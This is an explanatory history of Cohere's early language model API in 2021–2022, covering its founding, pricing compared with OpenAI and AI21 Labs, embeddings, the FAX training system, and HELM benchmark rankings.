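# Cohere's early language model API, 2021–2022

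## Language models as a paid service before Cohere's launch

Cohere is a company in Toronto that sells access to language models over the internet. Aidan Gomez, Ivan Zhang and Nick Frosst started it in 2019, and it opened its service to the general public in November 2021. A language model is a program that takes in a piece of text and produces a likely continuation. Cohere's customers used its models through an API (application programming interface), which passes text from a customer's own software to a model on the provider's computers and returns the result. The best-known service of this kind in 2021 was run by the American company OpenAI and built on a model named GPT-3. AI21 Labs, a company in Tel Aviv, ran another.

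### One prediction, many tasks

A language model works on tokens, which are pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary. A token may be a short word, a fragment such as "tion" or, in some vocabularies, a whole phrase. GPT-3 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. *Jurassic-1* (Lieber, Sharir et al.), AI21 Labs' white paper on its own models, reports that 1,000 characters of English come to roughly 227 GPT-3 tokens.

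The model computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary being the next one, given the text so far. The software picks a token, often but not always the most probable, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text. It repeats this step about a hundred times to produce a paragraph. GPT-3 and its commercial rivals are transformers, a kind of neural network that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. A transformer relates each token directly to the other tokens in view, however far apart they are, whereas earlier networks mostly processed a sentence one position at a time.

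Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside the network, until its predictions fit real text better. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters. Brown, Mann and colleagues trained it on 300 billion tokens, mostly from web pages (*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, 2020).

This training doesn't target a particular task, but the same prediction step can do many tasks if the customer sets up the text properly. In few-shot prompting, the customer puts a handful of worked examples into the model's input (the prompt) and leaves the model itself unchanged. To sort its mail, for example, a shop could write out three customer messages, each followed by the label "billing" or "delivery", and then a fourth message with no label. The most likely continuation is a label, though it may be the wrong one. For a summary, the examples are long texts followed by short versions, and for a product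 description, they are lists of features followed by finished copy.

Classification doesn't require the model to write anything. Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 the possible answers and compared the probability of each as a continuation. An answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given what precedes it, so a long answer tends to score lower than a short one simply because it has more tokens. For most tasks, they therefore compared probabilities per token.

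Examples in the prompt made GPT-3 more accurate. On TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions, it answered 64.3% correctly with only an instruction, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with many. On Natural Questions, which asks for more detailed facts, the scores were 14.6%, 23.0% and 29.9%. A much smaller model trained for that task reached 36.6%. Prompting was convenient in 2020, but it was often not the most accurate method.

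Accuracy also varied with the format of the prompt. Lieber and colleagues gave AI21's largest model the same multiple-choice science questions in six layouts that differed only in the wording of the labels (such as "Q:" or "Question:") and the number of line breaks. Accuracy ranged from 47.5% to 49.7%. The number of examples was limited too, because GPT-3 could take in at most 2,048 tokens at a time, about 9,000 characters of English. Brown and colleagues typically fitted in between 10 and 100 examples. Lieber and colleagues thought that summarizing and paraphrasing required many examples to convey what the customer wants, but examples of those tasks are long, so fewer fit.

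Fine-tuning gets around the limit. The provider trains the model further on the customer's own examples, which changes its parameters, so the examples no longer have to be in the prompt. Brown and colleagues wrote that this usually takes thousands to hundreds of thousands of labeled examples, and warned that a model trained on a narrow set may do badly on inputs that look different. AI21 Labs advertised custom models from as few as 50 to 100 examples in *Announcing AI21 Studio and Jurassic-1 Language Models*. The two figures don't quite conflict, because Brown and colleagues meant what strong results on research tests had usually taken, while AI21 meant the minimum a customer needed to begin.

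### Embeddings

Many businesses need to find and group the text they already have more than they need new text. A model can help by turning each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Cohere called its models that produce embeddings "representation models" and those that continue a text "generation models".

The usual measure of likeness between two embeddings is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them when one draws each list as an arrow from the origin. For lists *a* and *b*:

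cosine similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / (length of *a* × length of *b*)

The length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The similarity is 1 for arrows that point the same way and 0 for arrows at right angles. Cohere's *Similarity Between Words and Sentences*, a later teaching page, starts by giving each film title two numbers, which can be read as amounts of action and comedy. *Rush Hour* is [6, 5] and *Rush Hour 2* is [7, 4]. The top of the fraction is 6×7 + 5×4 = 62, the lengths are √61 and √65, and the similarity is 0.98. *You've Got Mail* [0, 5] and *Taken* [7, 0] have nothing in common on this scale, so their similarity is 0.

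Real embeddings are much longer, and a person usually can't say what a given entry stands for. With a Cohere model more recent than those of 2021, which produces 1,024 numbers per text, the same page compares three short sentences:

| Pair of texts | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| "I like to be in my house" / "I enjoy staying home" | 0.82 |
| "I like to be in my house" / "the isotope 238u decays to 206pb" | 0.20 |
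| "I enjoy staying home" / "the isotope 238u decays to 206pb" | 0.20 |

The first two sentences share hardly any words, so a keyword search for one would probably miss the other. A search system built on embeddings computes the list of numbers for every document once, computes another for each query as it arrives, and returns the documents with the highest scores. The unrelated pairs score 0.20 rather than 0, so the customer has to find the threshold for "similar" by trial and error.

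### Why rent a model

Language models were sold as a service because they were expensive to train and run. AI21 trained its models on over 800 GPUs (the processors that do most of this computing) over many months, according to Lieber and colleagues. The larger model, with 178 billion parameters, takes more than 356 gigabytes of memory to store. The largest GPU of the time had 80, so a customer would need at least five of them to run the model. At OpenAI, Brown and colleagues found that a bug had left some test questions in GPT-3's training data, but they did not retrain the model because they could not justify the cost.

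Estimates of the cost of training a model vary widely. In May 2021 Radical Ventures, Cohere's first investor, put it at millions of dollars, and that November Gomez told VentureBeat it was tens to hundreds of millions. Both had something to gain from a high figure, since expensive training gives firms a reason to rent a model instead. VentureBeat itself put the cost of training Megatron 530B, a model from Nvidia and Microsoft with three times as many parameters as GPT-3, in the millions. The top of Gomez's range is hard to reconcile with that figure unless it includes salaries and failed runs. Even the low figure was more than most firms could afford for tasks such as sorting mail.

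Running a model is cheap compared with training it, if the machines stay busy. Brown and colleagues estimated that GPT-3 could generate 100 pages for about 0.4 kilowatt-hours, a few cents' worth of electricity. The machines cost far more than the power, and VentureBeat cited an estimate of at least $87,000 a year to run GPT-3 on a single rented cloud server. A provider can spread the server and training costs over thousands of customers, which a small firm with a few hundred texts a day can't do.

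Renting a model also has drawbacks. The provider decides who may use it and for what, and can change or withdraw it. The provider may not tell customers basic details about the model, such as its size. OpenAI did not give the sizes of its Curie and Davinci models in its documentation, so Lieber and colleagues inferred them by running tests and comparing the scores with those in the GPT-3 paper.

### OpenAI and AI21 Labs open their services

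On 11 June 2020, OpenAI announced an API with a "text in, text out" interface for virtually any task in English. Customers could steer it with a few examples or train it on their own dataset. OpenAI ran the service as a private beta, open only to customers it had approved, and reviewed each application built on the API before it could go live. The beta was free for the first two months, as VentureBeat reported in *OpenAI launches an API to commercialize its research*. Companies such as Algolia, Quizlet and Reddit had tried the service before the announcement. In July, the MIT Technology Review article *OpenAI's new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good—and completely mindless* reported that OpenAI was still gradually giving access to selected people, and that a paid subscription for businesses would follow later in the year.

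OpenAI gave three reasons for selling access to its models instead of publishing them. It needed the revenue, few companies could have run models that large, and it could cut off customers who misused the API but could not recall a model once it was published.

For fourteen months, it was hard to get access to a model of GPT-3's size through an open sign-up page. Then, on 11 August 2021, AI21 Labs launched AI21 Studio as an open beta. Anyone could register and immediately use the 178-billion-parameter Jurassic-1 Jumbo or a smaller model with 7.5 billion parameters. AI21 capped the amount of text a user could generate. Developers whose applications had real users had to apply for a custom model, and AI21 reviewed those applications by hand before letting them pay by usage.

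AI21's press release wrongly called Jumbo the world's largest language model. Jumbo had 3 billion more parameters than GPT-3, but VentureBeat pointed out in *AI21 Labs trains a massive language model to rival OpenAI's GPT-3* that it was no larger than the Asian models PanGu-Alpha, HyperCLOVA or Wu Dao 2.0. In its launch post, AI21 claimed more cautiously that no larger model had ever been open to developers for general use.

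By the late summer of 2021, OpenAI had a competitor of about equal strength. Lieber and colleagues ran Jumbo and OpenAI's Davinci through ten tests without examples in the prompt, and both averaged 66.7%. The company was testing its own product, but it published the test code and reported the tasks on which Davinci did better. Jumbo's clearer advantage was its vocabulary of about 250,000 tokens, many of them whole phrases. The same English text took 28% fewer tokens than with GPT-3, which left room for more examples in a prompt.

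### Cohere's founding and first large round

Gomez co-wrote *Attention Is All You Need* with seven others while working at Google Brain, Google's AI research group, and affiliated with the University of Toronto. According to the paper's author note, he and Łukasz Kaiser spent "countless long days" on tensor2tensor, the software that replaced the team's earlier code and greatly sped up the research. Frosst also came from Google Brain, where he published with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. Zhang had dropped out of computer science at the University of Toronto to work for a friend's genomics company. According to Canadian Business, he spent his evenings studying with Gomez at Google Brain's Toronto office, until Hinton ran into him one night and asked where his security badge was. Gomez and Zhang both contributed to FOR.ai, an open research collective.

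The idea for the company came out of a talk Gomez gave in 2019. People from Radical Ventures, a Toronto venture capital firm, heard about the talk and asked whether he had a startup in mind. He proposed training a transformer on text from the whole internet, and they invested. Canadian Business reports that Gomez and Zhang launched Cohere that year and that Frosst had joined by January 2020. Radical Ventures says it worked with all three before they incorporated, and Cohere counts all three as founders.

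The founders debated what to sell for months before they settled on a general platform that other companies could plug into their own products. They worked for about a year before announcing the company in May 2021. Gomez said then that the aim was to "bring that technology out of these incredibly affluent organizations", according to the University of Toronto article *Startup launched by U of T alumni helps companies' computers talk to customers*.

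On 7 September 2021 Cohere announced a $40 million Series A, its first large funding round. Index Ventures led the round, and Section 32, Radical Ventures and several well-known researchers, including Hinton and Fei-Fei Li, took part. The press release, which Private Capital Journal (2021) reprinted, says the money would go towards expanding the team and speeding up adoption of the platform. BetaKit's *Cohere raises $40 million USD to make natural language processing more accessible* adds that the round brought total funding to about $50 million, that Cohere had around 40 employees, and that it wanted to hire in engineering and sales. Cohere then had three partner companies, including the chatbot maker Ada. BetaKit also repeated a newspaper report that general users would get access that week, but general availability came on 15 November.

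Cohere's place among the first companies to sell a large language model through an API depends on whether they are ranked by first outside use or by open sign-up. OpenAI had outside users well before Cohere, with pilot customers by June 2020, when Cohere was still in stealth. Cohere's partners may have started before AI21 opened its beta in August 2021, but AI21 was the first of the three to let anyone sign up. Its co-chief executive, Ori Goshen, was still emphasizing this in 2023, when Calcalist reported his claim that AI21 had been the first company to offer such models without a waiting list. Cohere was second, launching three days before OpenAI dropped its waiting list for supported countries on 18 November 2021. OpenAI attributed the change to better safeguards, and repeated in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) that it had grown more confident of catching misuse.

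Cohere can fairly be called one of the first companies to offer language models as a paid service, if that means one of three that opened such services within about a year and a half, but it was not the first. The market it entered already had users, as OpenAI had tens of thousands of developers on its platform by the time it dropped its waiting list.

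## The November 2021 launch, its prices and the comparison with GPT-3

### What Cohere put on sale

Cohere opened its platform to the public on 15 November 2021. It sold English generation and representation models, and VentureBeat reported that customers could choose between small, medium and large versions.

At the November 2021 launch, Cohere probably offered only one size of representation model, the type used for embeddings. In its release notes, Cohere introduced medium and large representation models under version names dated 17 February 2022. The only older version it mentioned was a small one dated 15 November 2021, the day of the launch. VentureBeat also reported a range of launch rates for generation but a single rate for representation, which is consistent with there being one size.

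That first model accepted at most 512 tokens per text, and the February versions doubled the limit. Cohere still advised customers to keep texts under 128 tokens, about a paragraph. Its software cut anything longer into pieces and averaged their embeddings, so a long contract covering several subjects could get an embedding that was not very close to any one subject.

The trade site Datatechvibe, which carried the launch announcement almost word for word, reported that customers could fine-tune the generation models and that fine-tuning for representation models would follow soon. Cohere also said that its models had billions of parameters and outperformed other commercially available ones, but the announcement gave no scores. Gomez wouldn't say how large the models were, and told Vanian (2022), in *Why businesses are buzzing over transformers*, that size is a poor guide to how well a model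 does everyday business tasks. He may well have been right, but without sizes or test results, customers had to try the models on their own data.

### Cohere's case against its rivals

Gomez argued that Cohere had both kinds of model, a choice of sizes, easier tools and lower prices. OpenAI, whose GPT-3 was the obvious comparison, already offered much of this.

By March 2021, OpenAI's service did more than generate text. *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021) described new endpoints for search, classification and question answering. To classify a text, the customer supplied a collection of labeled examples. The software found the examples closest to the text and put them in the prompt, and GPT-3 supplied the label. The collection could therefore be much larger than a prompt. Cohere didn't add a Classify endpoint until March 2022, along with its xlarge model, so OpenAI was ahead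 on classification when Cohere launched its API. OpenAI also had customers who used GPT-3 for search. One of them, the search company Algolia, tested it on 2.1 million news articles and reported precision of 91% or better.

Cohere had a better case on embeddings, which it was selling as a finished product in November 2021 while OpenAI offered at most a free beta. A search endpoint can find documents that match a query, but a customer who wants to group texts by subject or train its own small classifier needs the embeddings themselves, which are lists of numbers. OpenAI's forum post *Introducing Embeddings* announced an embeddings endpoint for all API users as a public beta, free through the end of 2021. The post is undated, so it isn't clear which company was first. The formal announcement, OpenAI's *Introducing text and code embeddings* (2022), followed on 25 January and listed separate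 models for comparing texts, searching text and searching code, the first two in four sizes each.

Embeddings proved to be a good choice. OpenAI withdrew its three specialized endpoints the next year and gave existing users until 3 December 2022 to move. In *Deprecation of Answers, Classification, and Search*, OpenAI said that newer techniques had produced better results, and it recommended replacing the question-answering endpoint with search based on embeddings.

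OpenAI also sold its model in a choice of sizes. GPT-3 came in four, named Ada, Babbage, Curie and Davinci from smallest to largest, while Cohere had three.

Ease of use is harder to judge. Gomez told VentureBeat that a company needed just three lines of code to use Cohere's models. But OpenAI's API was simple too, with a web page for trying out prompts and a library of examples to copy. OpenAI said in March 2021 that many of its developers had no traditional background in AI or software engineering, and that several first experienced programming through the API. It's hard to see how Cohere's API could have been much easier to use.

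Gomez also told Vanian that most rival tools did only one task well. That doesn't describe GPT-3, which by March 2021 was running in more than 300 applications, from games to summaries of customer feedback. His other complaint was that the big cloud companies would build custom language software for a bank but had no comparable easy tools for startups and students. This was truer of Microsoft, whose Azure OpenAI Service offered GPT-3 to large firms with added security and compliance features, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI makes GPT-3 generally available through its API*. But from 18 November a startup in a supported country could get access to GPT-3 directly from OpenAI.

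### What it cost

Cohere charged by the character. VentureBeat reported launch rates per 10,000 characters of $0.0025 to $0.12 for generation, depending on model size, and $0.019 for representation. Fine-tuned models cost twice the normal rate. Generation customers paid for both input and output text. VentureBeat wrote that customers of the other models paid for output characters only, but a representation model outputs a list of numbers, so Cohere presumably counted input characters. If so, embedding 10,000 documents of 2,000 characters each cost $38.

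A customer who sent 100,000 requests to a generation model, each with 2,000 characters of input and 500 of output, would use 250 million characters, or 25,000 blocks of 10,000. The bill would be $62.50 at the lowest rate and $3,000 at the highest.

Four-fifths of that bill is for input. Few-shot examples count as input, so the customer pays for them with every request. Fine-tuning removes the need for them but doubles the rate, so it saves money only if it cuts the total text by more than half. If 1,500 of the 2,000 input characters are examples, fine-tuning shrinks each request from 2,500 characters to 1,000. The cost at the highest rate then falls from $3,000 to $2,400, leaving aside any charge for the fine-tuning itself.

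OpenAI charged by the token. Davinci cost $0.06 per 1,000 tokens in November 2021, according to Tharun P (2021), in *OpenAI makes GPT-3 universally available to developers*. The Decoder's *OpenAI cuts prices for GPT-3 by two thirds* lists the same price for Davinci up to the end of August 2022, along with prices for the smaller models. OpenAI had probably not changed those in the meantime either, since The Decoder describes the cut as coming after almost two years. At about four characters per token, the 250 million characters come to 62.5 million tokens:

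| Model | Price | Cost of 100,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 Ada | $0.0008 per 1,000 tokens | $50 |
| Cohere, lowest rate | $0.0025 per 10,000 characters | $62.50 |
| GPT-3 Babbage | $0.0012 per 1,000 tokens | $75 |
| GPT-3 Curie | $0.006 per 1,000 tokens | $375 |
| Cohere, highest rate | $0.12 per 10,000 characters | $3,000 |
| GPT-3 Davinci | $0.06 per 1,000 tokens | $3,750 |

Cohere's most expensive model was 20% cheaper than OpenAI's most expensive, and its cheapest was 25% more expensive than OpenAI's cheapest. The 20% figure depends on how characters are converted to tokens. At AI21's measured rate of 227 GPT-3 tokens per 1,000 characters, Davinci would cost about $3,400 and Cohere's model would be only 12% cheaper.

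VentureBeat wrote that Cohere's prices were in some cases a fraction of what rivals charged. Compared with GPT-3, this was true only for a customer who replaced Davinci with one of Cohere's smaller models, and that customer could have saved as much by switching to Ada. The prices also don't show which service was better value, because nobody outside Cohere knew how its largest model compared with Davinci.

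Cohere offered a larger free trial than OpenAI. It gave new users credits for up to 300 million characters over their first three months. That figure probably assumed the cheapest model, because Cohere's trial credit was later worth $75, which buys exactly 300 million characters at the lowest rate. At the highest rate, $75 buys 6.25 million characters. OpenAI gave new users $18 in credit for three months, which Tharun P worked out as 300,000 Davinci tokens, or about 1.2 million characters.

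Cohere's price advantage at the top of the range did not last. On 1 September 2022 OpenAI cut Davinci to $0.02 per 1,000 tokens, which brings the 100,000 requests down to $1,250, less than half of what they cost at Cohere's highest launch rate. OpenAI cut its embedding prices as well. Its cheapest embedding model had cost $0.008 per 1,000 tokens, or about $0.02 per 10,000 characters, almost the same as Cohere's launch rate, and now cost half that. (Its most expensive one had cost 75 times as much.)

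Cohere changed its prices on 18 October 2022, according to Plushcap's *October 2022 Summaries* (2022), a digest of company blogs. A free tier replaced the $75 credit. A trial key let developers experiment for as long as they liked but limited how many requests they could send in a given time. To serve real users, they needed a paid production key. Cohere's *Pricing Update and New Dashboard UI* says that production keys had no such limit, while Plushcap describes much higher limits. Cohere also made embeddings and classification cheaper.

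The Generate and Embed endpoints now each charged the same rate for every size of model. Cohere presented this as a simplification, but it came seven weeks after OpenAI's price cut and looks at least partly like a response. At launch, a customer with an easy task could choose a small model and pay about a fiftieth of the top rate, but after October 2022 the only advantage of a smaller model was speed.

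### Chips and money

Two days after the launch, Google Cloud (2021) announced a multi-year agreement to provide computing for Cohere's platform. Cohere would develop and run many of its products on TPUs (tensor processing units), Google's chips for machine learning. The announcement did not include a price or the amount of computing Cohere would get.

The agreement with Google made Cohere dependent on a competitor, since Google also sold language software. OpenAI was in a similar position with Microsoft, which had invested $1 billion in it and held an exclusive license to GPT-3. Neither Cohere nor OpenAI owned the data centers its models needed.

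On 15 February 2022 Cohere announced a $125 million Series B round led by the investment firm Tiger Global. Radical Ventures, Index Ventures and Section 32 invested again, and the round brought the total raised to over $170 million, according to BetaKit's *Cohere closes $125 million USD Series B round led by Tiger Global*. Cohere planned to spend the money on the platform, more staff and an office in Palo Alto under Bill MacCartney, who came from Apple. It said its user base had grown by over 800% since the previous round closed, but gave no absolute number. The starting point may have been very low, because the previous round came two months before the public could sign up.

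Gomez told BetaKit that Cohere was rapidly adding computing capacity to train its next generation of models. At the time of the same funding round, he told Vanian that a "largest model battle" was not a productive direction for the field. Cohere released a model called Extremely Large about two weeks later. Gomez's two statements are compatible if he only meant that size shouldn't be the goal, but Cohere was clearly still scaling up.

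### FAX, the training software

In April 2022, Cohere engineers Yoo, Perlin and colleagues published the technical report *Scalable Training of Language Models using JAX pjit and TPUv4*. It describes FAX, the company's in-house software for training large models, and explains why FAX replaced an older system.

The basic problem in training a large model, as in running one, is memory. The version of xlarge that Stanford later tested has 52.4 billion parameters. In training, each parameter is commonly a four-byte number, so the parameters alone take about 210 gigabytes. Yoo and colleagues used the 40-gigabyte version of the A100, Nvidia's leading chip at the time, as their reference, and it would take six of those to hold the parameters. For each parameter, the software also stores a gradient, which it uses to adjust the parameter, and two more numbers required by Adam, the adjustment method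 in the report's tests. That makes sixteen bytes per parameter, or about 840 gigabytes in total, which would require 21 chips before counting the intermediate results of the computation.

There are three common ways to spread the work over many chips.

In data parallelism, every chip has a complete copy of the model and works on a different share of the training text. The chips then average their gradients so that all the copies change in the same way. This speeds up training but doesn't help with a model that is too big for one chip.

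Pipeline parallelism divides a transformer's stack of layers among several chips. Each layer works on the output of the one below, so the first chip runs the bottom few layers and passes its results to the second chip, and so on up the stack. The chips then compute the gradients in reverse order. They don't need fast connections, because each hands over its results only once in each direction. But they spend a lot of time waiting. With three chips and one batch of text, only one chip is working at any moment.

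Google's GPipe method reduces the waiting by cutting the batch into smaller pieces, so that the first chip can start on the second piece while the second chip handles the first. If *p* chips process *m* pieces and every step takes equally long, a pass through the model takes *m* + *p* − 1 steps, and each chip works during *m* of them:

share of time idle = (*p* − 1) / (*m* + *p* − 1)

Three chips spend two-thirds of the time waiting with one piece and a quarter with six. Another method, PipeDream, reduces the waiting further but computes some adjustments from out-of-date parameters.

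Tensor parallelism splits each layer across several chips. Most of a layer's work is multiplying its input by a large table of parameters. If the table has 8,000 columns, eight chips can each hold 1,000 and compute an eighth of the result. The chips work at the same time, but they have to exchange results after most layers, which is only practical if the connections between them are very fast. Google's TPU Pods, large groups of TPUs wired closely together, have such connections.

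Cohere's older system could only use pipeline parallelism. FAX can use pipeline, tensor and data parallelism, and Yoo and colleagues found that the last two were enough as long as the model fitted on one closely connected group of chips. In their comparison on a model with 350 million parameters, the pipeline version lost time to idle chips even with GPipe.

FAX relies on pjit, a function in Google's programming library JAX. The engineer arranges the chips in a grid and specifies how to divide the model's inputs and outputs along each side of the grid. The software then works out how to divide most of the steps in between. For example, with 32 chips in a four-by-eight grid, FAX could train four copies of a model, each spread over eight chips. This makes it easy to try a different balance between copying the model and splitting it.

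Yoo and colleagues also measured how large a model they could fit on a slice, or part, of a Pod of TPU v4s, Google's newest chips at the time. The number in a slice's name is how many processor cores it has.

| Slice | Largest model (parameters) | Time per training step |
|---|---|---|
| v4-16 | 13.7 billion | 0.87 seconds |
| v4-128 | 86.6 billion | 1.52 seconds |
| v4-512 | 340 billion | 6.21 seconds |

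These tests measured capacity and are not evidence that Cohere trained a model with 340 billion parameters. Each step processed a single text of 2,048 tokens. At 6.21 seconds per step, processing the 300 billion tokens that OpenAI used for GPT-3 would take about 29 years. A real training run processes many texts per step, which uses the chips far more efficiently but takes more memory. The largest practical model for each slice is therefore smaller than the one in the table.

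Moving from TPU v3 to TPU v4 made training 1.7 times as fast. The new chip's peak computing power was more than double the old one's (275 trillion operations per second against 122), so FAX was not yet using it fully. Computing the model's predictions became twice as fast, but computing the gradients became only 1.6 times as fast, probably because the chips spent more of that time communicating. The test model had just 124 million parameters, less than 1/400 as many as xlarge, so the gain for a large model could be quite different.

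Yoo and colleagues acknowledged that machines fail during long training runs and that restarting without losing much work is complicated. They also noted that bugs can be hard to notice, because a network with a bug in its training code often still learns, only slightly less well than it should.

The engineers did not say which of Cohere's commercial models they had trained with FAX. According to the figures in the table, a model the size of xlarge would fit on a v4-128 slice. But the first xlarge is dated 1 March 2022, and in April the engineers wrote that they had only recently gained access to TPU v4, so Cohere may have trained that model with FAX on older chips, or with the system that FAX replaced.

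## Larger models, outside tests and retirement, 2022 to 2026

Cohere released its Extremely Large model, xlarge, as a beta on 1 March 2022. It could handle 1,024 tokens at a time, half as many as GPT-3, and returned one output per request, so a customer who wanted five versions of a slogan had to send the prompt five times. Based only on internal tests, Cohere reported in *Extremely Large (Beta) Release* that xlarge did better than its large model on sentiment analysis, common sense reasoning and named entity recognition (finding names of people, companies and places in text).

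A second version, dated 9 June, took 2,048 tokens and ran four times as fast. Customers could set two penalties to discourage repetition. A frequency penalty lowers a token's probability further each time the token appears, while a presence penalty lowers it by a fixed amount however often the token has appeared. Cohere later fixed a bug that had weakened both penalties. The same update made the small, medium and large models more stable on unusual inputs.

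Between the two xlarge releases, Cohere retrained its smaller models on a new dataset and opened fine-tuning to all customers. In October it renamed fine-tuned models "custom models" and began showing customers performance metrics for each one. For classifiers, these included precision (the share of texts labeled "billing" that were about billing) and recall (the share of texts about billing that the model labeled "billing").

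### Classifying by prompt and by embedding

Cohere added the Classify endpoint on 8 March 2022. The customer sent a few labeled examples along with the texts to sort, and a small or medium generation model supplied the labels, according to Cohere's *Introducing Classification Endpoint* (2022). This was few-shot prompting, but the customer no longer had to lay out the prompt. Classify replaced an older function, Choose Best, which Cohere described as suited to picking the most likely completion of a sentence. Choose Best therefore probably compared the probability of each label as a continuation, as Brown and colleagues had done with GPT-3.

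The method is easy to start with because the model's training already captures some of the meaning of a word like "billing". But the examples must be included in every request, so a customer with forty labels soon runs out of space.

Cohere later moved Classify to its embedding models. Such a classifier turns each labeled example into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which it computes once and stores. In the simplest version, it averages the embeddings for each label and gives a new text the label whose average is most similar to the text's own embedding. Suppose a shop's two billing examples have the embeddings [5, 1] and [4, 2], and its two delivery examples have [1, 6] and [2, 4]. The averages are [4.5, 1.5] and [1.5, 5]. A new message with the embedding [2, 5] has a cosine similarity of 0.65 with the billing average and 0.996 with the delivery average, so the classifier labels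 it "delivery".

The examples no longer have to fit in a prompt, and each new text needs only one short computation. But the classifier no longer uses the labels' names and would work equally well if they were "A" and "B", so the customer has to define each label entirely through examples.

### Embedding long texts

Cohere's retrained representation models accepted texts of up to 4,096 tokens, four times the previous limit. The practical gain was smaller, because the software still split any text longer than 512 tokens and averaged the results, and Cohere advised customers to keep texts shorter than that.

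The software would split a 1,300-token contract into three pieces, of 512, 512 and 276 tokens if it filled each in turn. If it then took an unweighted average, the last piece would count for a third of the result despite holding only 21% of the text.

The average also obscures the differences between the pieces. If the first two pieces are about payment and the third is about ending the contract, with embeddings [1, 0], [1, 0] and [0, 1], the average is [0.67, 0.33]. A search for how to end the contract, [0, 1], would match the third piece perfectly, but its similarity to the average is only 0.45. A short memo that mentions both subjects equally, [1, 1], scores 0.71 and ranks above the contract that contains the clause.

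Averaging also discards the order of the pieces, and the model can't use a definition in the first piece to make sense of the third. A customer could avoid most of these problems by splitting documents at paragraph breaks and storing a separate embedding for each part, though this would make the index larger.

### The first outside test

Cohere's *Generation Benchmarks* reports that the March version of xlarge scored 0.805 on HellaSwag and 0.824 on PIQA, without examples in the prompt. In HellaSwag, a model chooses the most sensible of four endings to a short passage. In PIQA, it chooses the better of two ways to do a practical task. Guessing would score 0.25 and 0.5, respectively. The results were respectable for 2022, but these tests of everyday common sense reveal little about how well a model summarizes a complaint.

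*Language Models are Changing AI*, by Bommasani, Liang and Lee, announced HELM, a much broader test from Stanford University, on 17 November 2022. HELM compared 30 models from 12 organizations under the same conditions. Its 16 core scenarios included question answering, summarization, search and the classification of reviews. Where possible, the researchers measured seven things in each scenario: accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. They normally put five worked examples in the prompt, or fewer if five didn't fit.

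In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2023), Liang, Bommasani and colleagues wrote that they knew of no earlier public results for xlarge. They may have overlooked Cohere's two scores, or not counted them because they were for the beta.

To rank the models, they used win rates. On each scenario, they compared every model with every other and counted how often it was more accurate. With 28 models in the ranking (two models for writing code were left out), one that came fifth on a scenario would beat 23 of the other 27, a win rate of 85% for that scenario. The overall win rate is the average across scenarios. The paper charts these rates as bars without printed values, but the order is clear:

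| Cohere model | Parameters | Accuracy | Robustness | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xlarge (June 2022) | 52.4 billion | 5th | 7th | 6th |
| large (July 2022) | 13.1 billion | 12th | 14th | 12th |
| medium (July 2022) | 6.1 billion | 19th | 20th | 19th |
| small (July 2022) | 410 million | 28th | 26th | 27th |

Robustness here means accuracy after the researchers add typing errors and similar noise to the input, and fairness means accuracy after changes such as a switch of dialect. Only the ten most accurate models, including xlarge, won at least 55% of their comparisons. The best, OpenAI's text-davinci-002, won over 90%.

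Fifth place was a very good result for xlarge. OpenAI and Anthropic had tuned two of the four models ahead of it to follow instructions, which Cohere had not done with xlarge, and the other two had at least three times as many parameters. It finished just ahead of AI21's Jurassic-1 Jumbo and the original Davinci, both more than three times its size. Testing xlarge cost $1,743 at list prices, compared with $8,440 for Davinci.

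Large ranked five places below Davinci. Cohere's top model at the November 2021 launch was probably an earlier version of large, so customers who paid 20% less than OpenAI's price most likely got a weaker model.

On HellaSwag, xlarge scored 81.1%, second only to text-davinci-002 at 81.5% and close to Cohere's own measurement. Its score fell to 66% when the researchers applied the fairness changes. It was also poorly calibrated on that test. The probabilities it gave its answers differed from how often it was right by an average of 0.34, compared with 0.06 on NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories.

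The search results matter more for Cohere's business. Liang and colleagues had each model reorder 30 passages that a keyword method had found for a query. They scored each query as 1 divided by the position of the first relevant passage, or 0 if the top ten contained none. On the larger set of queries, the keyword method averaged 19.0%, and reordering by xlarge lowered the average to 17.6%. On a second set, with more complete relevance judgments and a different scoring rule, xlarge raised the score from 50.6% to 53.4%. Reordering passages was an unusual job for a generation model, and HELM did not cover Cohere's embeddings, the product the company sold for search.

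### How much the ranking depends on the test

Giving every model the same prompt is not entirely fair, because different prompts suit different models. Liang and colleagues tested Meta's OPT and Anthropic's model on a set of science questions in two ways. When they scored each answer separately and corrected for how common it was, OPT got 58.6% and Anthropic's model got 55.8%. When they listed all the answers in one prompt, as in an exam, OPT got 30.9% and Anthropic's model got 69.6%. They did not repeat this experiment on commercial models because of the cost, so it is unknown how much the choice of format would have changed xlarge's score.

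They also thought that their prompts suited small models badly, and that fine-tuning might be a better way to use those models. So although Cohere's small model came last, a customer who fine-tuned it on one narrow task could still have found it good enough.

Contamination is harder to deal with. If a model's training data included the test questions or very similar ones, its score overstates how well it handles new questions. Liang and colleagues couldn't check for this because they had no access to the training data of Cohere or most other companies.

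Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues at IBM later examined how stable a newer version of the ranking was in *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)* (2023). They found that adjacent models often swapped places when the test questions were redrawn at random, but models two places apart rarely did. The choice of scenarios mattered more, and they concluded that another equally sensible set of 16 would quite likely have produced a different order. The lead of xlarge over Jumbo or Davinci is therefore weak evidence that it was the better model, but the gap between fifth and nineteenth place is too wide to be an accident.

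### From continuing text to following instructions

A model like xlarge continues whatever text it gets. If the prompt is "Write me three bullet points for my resume", a plausible continuation is a second request, because such sentences often appear in lists of requests. Few-shot prompting works around this by making the desired answer the natural continuation. Instruction tuning removes the need for this workaround. The developer trains the finished model further on instructions paired with good responses, often using people's ratings of its answers as well. HELM showed how much this could achieve, ranking Anthropic's tuned model, with 52 billion parameters, one place behind a Microsoft and Nvidia model ten times its size.

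Cohere's Command beta, dated 8 November 2022, was "conditioned to respond well to single-statement commands", according to the company's *Current Model Upgrades + New Command Beta Model*. It appeared within about a week of HELM's publication, too late for its first round of tests.

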